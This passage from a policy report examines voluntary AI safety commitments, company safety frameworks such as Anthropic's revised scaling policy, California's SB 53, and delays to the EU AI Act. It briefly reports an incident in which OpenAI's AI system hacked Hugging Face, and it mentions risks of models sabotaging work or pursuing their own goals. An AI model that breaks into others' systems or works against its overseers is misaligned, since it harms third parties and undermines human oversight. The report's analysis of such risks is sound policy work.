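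Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered federal requirements in return. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Regular audits would fill one of the largest gaps in the 2023 pledge. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

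A few days later, the White House offered Congress a different trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that if Congress blocked state AI laws, the White House would support a children's online safety bill, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people, and federal age verification. None of these measures would replace a state law on testing powerful models or securing their weights.

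None of the attempts in Congress had become law by early December 2026. States were still taking the lead, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably makes a freeze on state laws without strong federal rules less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The president could veto such a standard.

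The industry reasonably objects to following many different state laws, and a single good federal standard would be simpler. But banning state laws before that standard exists would also weaken voluntary commitments. Since January 2025, the threat of regulation for American AI companies has come mainly from the states. If Congress removed that threat for three years and put nothing in its place, a company would have less to fear from dropping an expensive promise.

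### The four tests

It is unknown whether the commitments made AI models safer. One way to find out would be to compare how signers tested and secured their models before and after July 2023 with how non-signers, such as the French developer Mistral, did so over the same period. Much of the evidence would have to come from the companies' internal records. The comparison would still be imperfect because the first signers included the richest developers and those most interested in safety.

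The government learned little from the pledge itself, because the companies did not have to report to officials. Wang and colleagues could find only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had a continuing arrangement by the end of 2024 to share non-public safety information with the government. Officials could have learned much more from the companies' reports under the executive order, but those reports were not public, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were.

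The pledge probably did not delay the first binding rule, which followed just over three months later. It may even have helped by giving officials a list of topics that the largest developers had already accepted. It is harder to say whether the pledge made Congress see a statute as less urgent. Congress has often failed to pass technology laws when no pledge existed, so its inaction is not good evidence that this pledge delayed one.

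The White House revised the commitments easily at first, correcting their scope within two months. Nobody has updated them since, although the 2023 text barely covers the AI agents that companies now sell to carry out long tasks on their own. A new version would need an administration that wanted one and companies with some reason to sign.

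## The Seoul commitments and AI companies' safety frameworks

The White House commitments called for AI companies to test their models but did not specify what the companies should do after a bad result. A second voluntary agreement, ten months later, was meant to address this. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had agreed to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China.

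A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy that links dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, to the safeguards the company says it will apply.

### What the companies promised

The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

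1. assess a model's risks, including before releasing it;
2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe the safeguards that would keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold.

If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The White House pledge contained no commitment this strong. The thresholds also had to be clear enough for someone to tell whether a model had crossed them.

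But the companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". The text named no body to check compliance and set no penalty. A company could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 governments agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds. In late 2025, however, the companies were still using quite different ones.

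### Who published a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026), so the Seoul commitments did not prompt those three frameworks. The commitments probably had more effect on other companies. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that nine more companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline (METR, 2025).

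Four companies joined the original 16 after the summit. The table shows the status of all 20 signers in December 2025 and is based mainly on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index.

| Status | Signers |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft by March 2025, new version that August | xAI |
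| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

No other company published a safety framework between March and December 2025. The deadline and the summit seem to have pressured companies for a few weeks, and those that ignored the pressure faced little more afterwards.

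A company could also publish a framework and still fall short of the Seoul commitments. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signers had missed at least one part of the commitments. The group named Meta, which did publish a framework, as well as Mistral and xAI.

### What reviewers found in the texts

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's did none of them. By this rough measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signers had published what they promised. (The measure is slightly too strict, because the Seoul text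 also let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating the risk.)

Frameworks that look alike can also lead to different decisions. Suppose a company develops a model that would help a novice make a known biological weapon, and a competitor already sells a model that is just as helpful. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so it would count the new model as dangerous. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and could argue that the new model adds nothing. If every company reasoned as Meta could, each new model could be a little more dangerous than the last without any of them crossing a threshold.

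*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most reserved discretion over major decisions with phrases like "may consider".

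These scores depend heavily on the benchmark, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. A new industry is likely to do badly when compared with nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, which is a more useful point of comparison. Much of the gap between that and the median is in governance, where a company could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit. Like the study of the White House commitments, however, this one measures only what companies wrote and cannot show what they did.

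### From a test result to a release

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Anthropic begins with quick tests of a model's biological knowledge. A model that did badly would probably be below the threshold, but the company's recent models pass most of these tests. Passing does not prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

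Since Anthropic cannot rule out the danger, it applies the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also controls which trusted users can bypass the classifiers, pays people who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights against theft. It can then release the model, and it has committed not to weaken these protections, whatever its competitors do. It explains its reasoning in a public Risk Report every three to six months.

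In practice, any strong new model will fall into the uncertain range and receive the safeguards by default, so the threshold no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. This is cautious, but it does little to help the company decide when a model is too dangerous to release even with safeguards.

The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed was clearer about who decides. Staff report their test results to a Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then advises OpenAI's leaders, who can also decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it.

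### Kept and missed commitments

The best-documented case of a framework changing a product dates from May 2025, when Anthropic first applied this set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, to some of its models. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the framework. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because blocking biological questions costs money and annoys some legitimate researchers, and demand from ordinary customers would be unlikely to produce such a safeguard.

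The same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but a revised footnote also excluded other sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may simply have corrected an unrealistic standard, but Anthropic should expect suspicion because it made the change in the month it had to meet the standard.

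In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. The policy also required tests to show that the model was safely below the next threshold, but the tests in one area had not been designed to do this. Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and it began tracking the gaps in its testing. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

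Few companies publish a list like this, and those that publish nothing have not necessarily done better. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI promised outside tests of its safeguards in its draft but dropped the promise in its August 2025 version. The company gave no clear justification, although the Seoul text required one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework. The original version stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says in it that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring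 to the industry measures.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot keep a model's risks acceptable | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Still required |
| Security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a state | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
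| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | A model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Mostly on individual models | Also a regular report on overall risk, and a list of safety goals |

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise had an escape clause in a footnote. At first, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

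Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a collective action problem, in which every company would gain from a shared pledge but none would sign it alone. Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. It thought the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help, and it saw little political interest in regulation.

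Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Events just before the rewrite fit this argument. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. If a model could do so, the old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. One could equally conclude that Anthropic removed the threshold because it was about to reach it. In Anthropic's favour, it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

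### The critics' case

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now trust no AI company's safety commitments. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's basic argument but agree that the company had let people believe the promise was binding. They also think a pause would have sent a much stronger warning than a report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies taking it. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and may now weaken them without adding anything in return.

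Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. Anthropic could have quietly used the escape clause for a promise it did not expect to keep, and they think it better that the company explained itself and began to publish more. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request such reviews.

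Honesty is a good reason for Anthropic not to leave a false promise in place, but it does not explain why the company made so few new commitments. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that it could have guaranteed a minimum budget for its safety goals, a commitment that would not depend on what competitors do.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some signers want AI development to stop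 and others want it to go faster, so they do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

The statement says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This charge is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Stelling and colleagues cite that revision as an example of how to change a framework openly. The charge fits the revised footnote of May 2025 somewhat better, though Anthropic recorded that change in a public log.

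### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

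Anthropic partly paused nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. It had clarified in April that it remained free to do so. But because it was no longer committed to pausing, nobody outside the company could have known when to expect this pause or objected if it had not happened.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

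Both can be right, because they measure different things. A company that starts training six weeks late may lose customers to a competitor. But it and everyone else continue researching better methods in the meantime, so the technology arrives at almost the same time. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to keep the model from being stolen. If the six weeks prevent a theft, that benefit outweighs the loss of two or three days.

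Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts come from a forecasting model and are uncertain, but they suggest that restricting how companies use a new AI model matters more than restricting when they start training the next one.

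### The antitrust suit

AI companies that cannot safely slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

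The suit's claims are only allegations, and companies that reach similar views in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. Separate frameworks carry little of this risk, because each company decides for itself what to publish. The risk is greater for promises that depend on what competitors do, such as Anthropic's promise in its new policy to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. If several companies made matching promises and then all slowed down, a court might infer that they had agreed to limit supply.

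White House backing may have eased such fears in 2023, but government encouragement alone does not make an agreement between competitors legal. A statute solves the problem more reliably, because companies can follow the same law without agreeing with each other. Whatever its merits, the suit therefore strengthens the argument for a formal rule.

### From voluntary text to state law

California was the first state to require the frameworks by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's code of practice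 contains similar requirements.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
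| Start | May 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's SB 53 copies most of the structure of the Seoul text. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds and choose safeguards, and if they materially change a framework, they must publish the reasons within 30 days. The law also requires regular reports on the risks of models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about.

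SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but leaves out the most demanding promise, because it does not itself forbid the company to release a model that crosses them. Such a release would break the law only if the company's own framework ruled it out.

The law also protects employees who report dangers, though less than its supporters had wanted. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

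### Enforcement in 2026

The first big test of SB 53 exposed a gap in it. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that OpenAI had received a subpoena on 29 September. But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's AI, probably because most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

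NHTSA's crash-reporting order works much better in this respect because it covered Waymo's harmless collisions with gates, which revealed a fault. An AI system breaking into another company's computers is a similar early warning even if no one is injured, and a state that wants to learn from incidents should ask for reports of such break-ins.

California can also impose only small fines. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.001 percent of the more than $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. The risk of a public investigation probably matters more to such a company than the fine. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to strengthen the rules and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

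### Did the frameworks shape the law, weaken it or delay it?

The companies' safety frameworks clearly shaped California's legislation. Legislators could take the idea of a capability threshold, and a sense of what a safety policy should contain, from a dozen existing policies. NHTSA could have built on developers' safety self-assessments in the same way, but it declined to make them compulsory.

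The frameworks may also have weakened the law. SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, which rewards cautious wording. A company that skips an outside test risks a fine if it wrote "outside experts will test every major model", but not if it wrote "we may consider outside testing". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and keeps its more ambitious policy voluntary. This probably makes it harder for California to fine the company for breaking the promises critics care about most.

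Other causes of the law's weakness are better documented. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill, objecting that it focused on the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. Industry lobbying then weakened SB 53, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Without the frameworks, California might have passed a stricter law or none at all.

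GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53's modest start on the grounds that a premature rule could entrench the wrong policy. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state evidence for writing better rules later. Like the provisional rule that Kessler and Sabel describe, this approach works only if officials check the companies' claims and the legislature acts on what they find. The new bill is an encouraging sign, though the OpenAI incident seems more likely to have prompted it than anything in the companies' reports.

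There is little sign that the frameworks delayed state law. SB 53 passed 16 months after the Seoul summit, while NHTSA has not proposed a performance standard for automated driving in the six years since its 2020 notice. The frameworks also do not appear to explain the lack of a federal law, since Congress has had many other reasons not to act. Amodei, whose company wrote the first framework, is now asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments and government testing, and wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

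### The four tests

The frameworks probably made some models safer. Anthropic changed a product by adding classifiers, and some other companies have adopted similar ones. It is unclear how much the Seoul commitments contributed, because Anthropic had already promised stronger safeguards in 2023. A good test would compare how easily experts can get dangerous biological advice from the models of companies that have published frameworks and companies that have not, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave both companies failing grades, but it also failed xAI, which has a framework. Its grades are based largely on published policies and disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a company can raise its grade by publishing more.

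Governments learned what a safety policy could contain. Anthropic's experience also suggests that even a developer with full access to a model often cannot tell whether the model has crossed a threshold. A legislature that wanted to ban models above a certain level of danger would face the same difficulty. Officials could have learned more from regular reports, but the Seoul commitments provided none, although SB 53 now requires some.

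A binding rule came sooner, at least in the states, though it requires much less than the companies promised in Seoul.

The frameworks are easy to revise. Anthropic's policy has reached version 3.4, its ninth version in about three years. Some of these revisions corrected mistakes, and amending a statute would have taken much longer. But the companies decide what to revise, and the governments that brokered the commitments have no say. A regulator can tighten its provisional guidance when the evidence gets worse, whereas a company may have the most to lose from a stricter policy just when one is needed.

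## Announced timetables for AI law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The governments behind the Seoul commitments set no date for a law to replace them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set a starting date for each set of duties. Two weeks earlier, the British government had promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models but gave no date. By December 2026, the EU had postponed the Act's most demanding duties by 12 to 16 months, and Britain had not introduced an AI bill.

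### What firms knew in August 2024

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and requires disclosure that some other systems are AI. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it is used in an area such as hiring, education or border control. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

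A company selling software that ranks job applicants could therefore work out in August 2024 that its product was high-risk and that its duties would begin two years later. It knew that it would have to manage risks, check its data for bias and run a quality management system, and it knew how large the penalties could be. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty for banned practices as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

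Until a duty in the EU AI Act applies, the Act serves as an announcement of what the duty will cover and when it will start. It carries much more authority than an entry in the US Unified Agenda, because changing a date requires a new law.

The company did not know how much testing for bias would be enough. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, technical documents written by European standards bodies. A company that follows a published standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume it complies. Without a standard, it has to interpret the law itself, and authorities in any of the 27 member states may disagree with its interpretation.

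The table compares the original dates with those that now apply. It draws on European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date, and on the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
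| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that a chatbot is AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, unchanged for others |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
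| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The missing standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act's text was not final until more than a year later, so they began work on requirements that were still changing. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the first high-risk duties had been due to begin. The rest were still in development that month.

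The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were late too. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish them, but its press release for 2 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), still listed them as a draft. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties.

By the summer of 2025, companies were asking for a delay. The Commission replied that there would be none at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, on 19 November, it proposed one in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

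The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the link to standards and made those two dates fixed. Fixed dates made planning easier, since companies would otherwise have had to wait for an announcement that could come at any time. They also prevented the duties from starting earlier if the standards were ready sooner than expected.

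Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes as a way to ensure that the necessary standards were in place first. The final law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm summary. That was six days before the original deadline. For eight months, then, a company with a high-risk system had to choose between preparing for a date that would probably move and relying on legislators to finish in time.

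### What else the Omnibus changed

Legislators also used the Omnibus to change some requirements. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people or property. They also moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. A machine maker that prepared on schedule may therefore have prepared for the AI Act's requirements when those in the machinery law will apply instead, although it can still use the AI Act's standards, once they exist, until the machinery standards are ready.

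For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that a single unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore sell it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch by the beginning of August 2026 to qualify.

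Developers change software often, which limits this exemption. But the exemption gives them a reason to avoid safety improvements large enough to count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

### Was the postponement justified?

The official reason for the delay is that companies could not comply efficiently with requirements that nobody had yet turned into technical terms. According to the European Union's regulation, delays to standards, guidance and national authorities made the burden heavier than expected, and keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. Banks were among those that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

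The cost argument depends mostly on the missing standards. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Paying the higher figure 16 months later saves a company only about €4,800 at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the company complied on time and a later standard forced it to redo a quarter of the work, the rework would cost about €10,100. Both sums are small for a large bank but matter more to a start-up with several high-risk products and few customers.

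One argument against delay is that it penalizes companies that prepared early, because competitors that waited saved their money and may now get clearer instructions. The size of this loss is unknown because there seems to be no good survey of how much companies had spent by November 2025 or how many stopped preparing once the Commission proposed the delay. Such a survey would also help show how much companies trust the dates in EU law.

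Companies now have less reason to believe announced dates, and as the carmaker example showed, even a small doubt about an announcement can make waiting the better choice. One high-risk standard has been published but the rest are unfinished, so a second postponement is a real possibility. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about the end of March 2027 for it to become law before December 2027. If it doesn't, the December date will look considerably firmer.

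The delay also gives companies that dislike the high-risk duties an incentive to slow the work on standards. Companies' experts help write European standards, and companies have now seen that late standards can postpone the duties. This doesn't mean that anyone slowed the work deliberately. Legislators could have weakened the incentive by preparing a simpler fallback, such as temporary specifications from the Commission that would apply if the standards were late.

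Another option was to start the duties for high-risk systems on time and delay the fines. The EU had already done this for general-purpose models, whose developers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. This would have ended the exemption for new products sooner and rewarded companies that had prepared. But a cautious company would still have had a legal duty it couldn't be sure it was meeting, and high-risk systems involve many more companies and authorities than general-purpose models do.

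Some critics think the delay did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU only gained time. The Commission's new schedule is already tight, since its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the delayed duties begin.

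### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, although there was no harmonised standard for them either. Developers instead had a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it with input from interested groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, less than a month before the duties took effect.

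The code has three chapters, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most advanced models and covers many of the same topics as the companies' own safety frameworks.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

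Meta refused to sign the voluntary code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance by its own methods. Kaplan's objection is fair to raise about any such code, because if regulators treat a voluntary code as the normal way to comply, its drafters can in practice add duties that legislators never approved.

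Providers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI can better predict how the European Commission will regulate them. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signers follow the code, and to reduce their paperwork. Signers can use the code to show that they comply, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so the interim code could stay in use for a long time.

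On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The companies deciding whether to sign therefore had a good idea of when enforcement would start, unlike those that made promises to the White House in 2023.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office make some commitments binding. This power covers AI systems that the office supervises directly, such as a chatbot run by the company that developed the underlying model. If a company under investigation offers commitments that would bring it into compliance, the office can accept them and close the case. If the company later breaks them, the office can fine it and add daily penalties until the company complies.

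### Did companies change anything before the deadlines?

Companies signal their intentions by signing the code, but many signers had already published safety frameworks. Mistral had not, and METR's index still listed none for it in December 2025, four months after it signed. Mistral may have written one and kept it private, but there was no visible change in its safety policy.

A second voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Yet the Omnibus gave companies whose systems were already on the market four more months to add the marks, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Legislators evidently thought many companies were not ready after two years' notice. SCL's *European Parliament and Council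 of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission had proposed a longer delay, until February 2027.

It is hard to find clear cases of a company withdrawing a feature or delaying a European launch because of the Act's dates. Apple held back AI features in Europe in 2024, for example, but blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Even a well-documented withdrawal would be ambiguous, because the company might have removed a dangerous product or a safe one that did not justify the work of complying.

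### Britain's promise without a date

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *IT Essentials*. After Labour won, the King's Speech that July set out the new government's plans, including an intention to legislate, but Nover reported in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government had pulled the AI bill from the speech at the last minute.

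Ministers then planned a short bill for that autumn that would have required developers to give their models to what is now the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that the government put the bill off until summer 2025 because it feared a backlash from the new US administration. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that in June 2025 the government postponed the bill by at least another year so that it could also cover issues such as copyright.

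Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had nearly confirmed that month that there would be no AI bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth, according to *AI*, a briefing by the campaign group Glitch.

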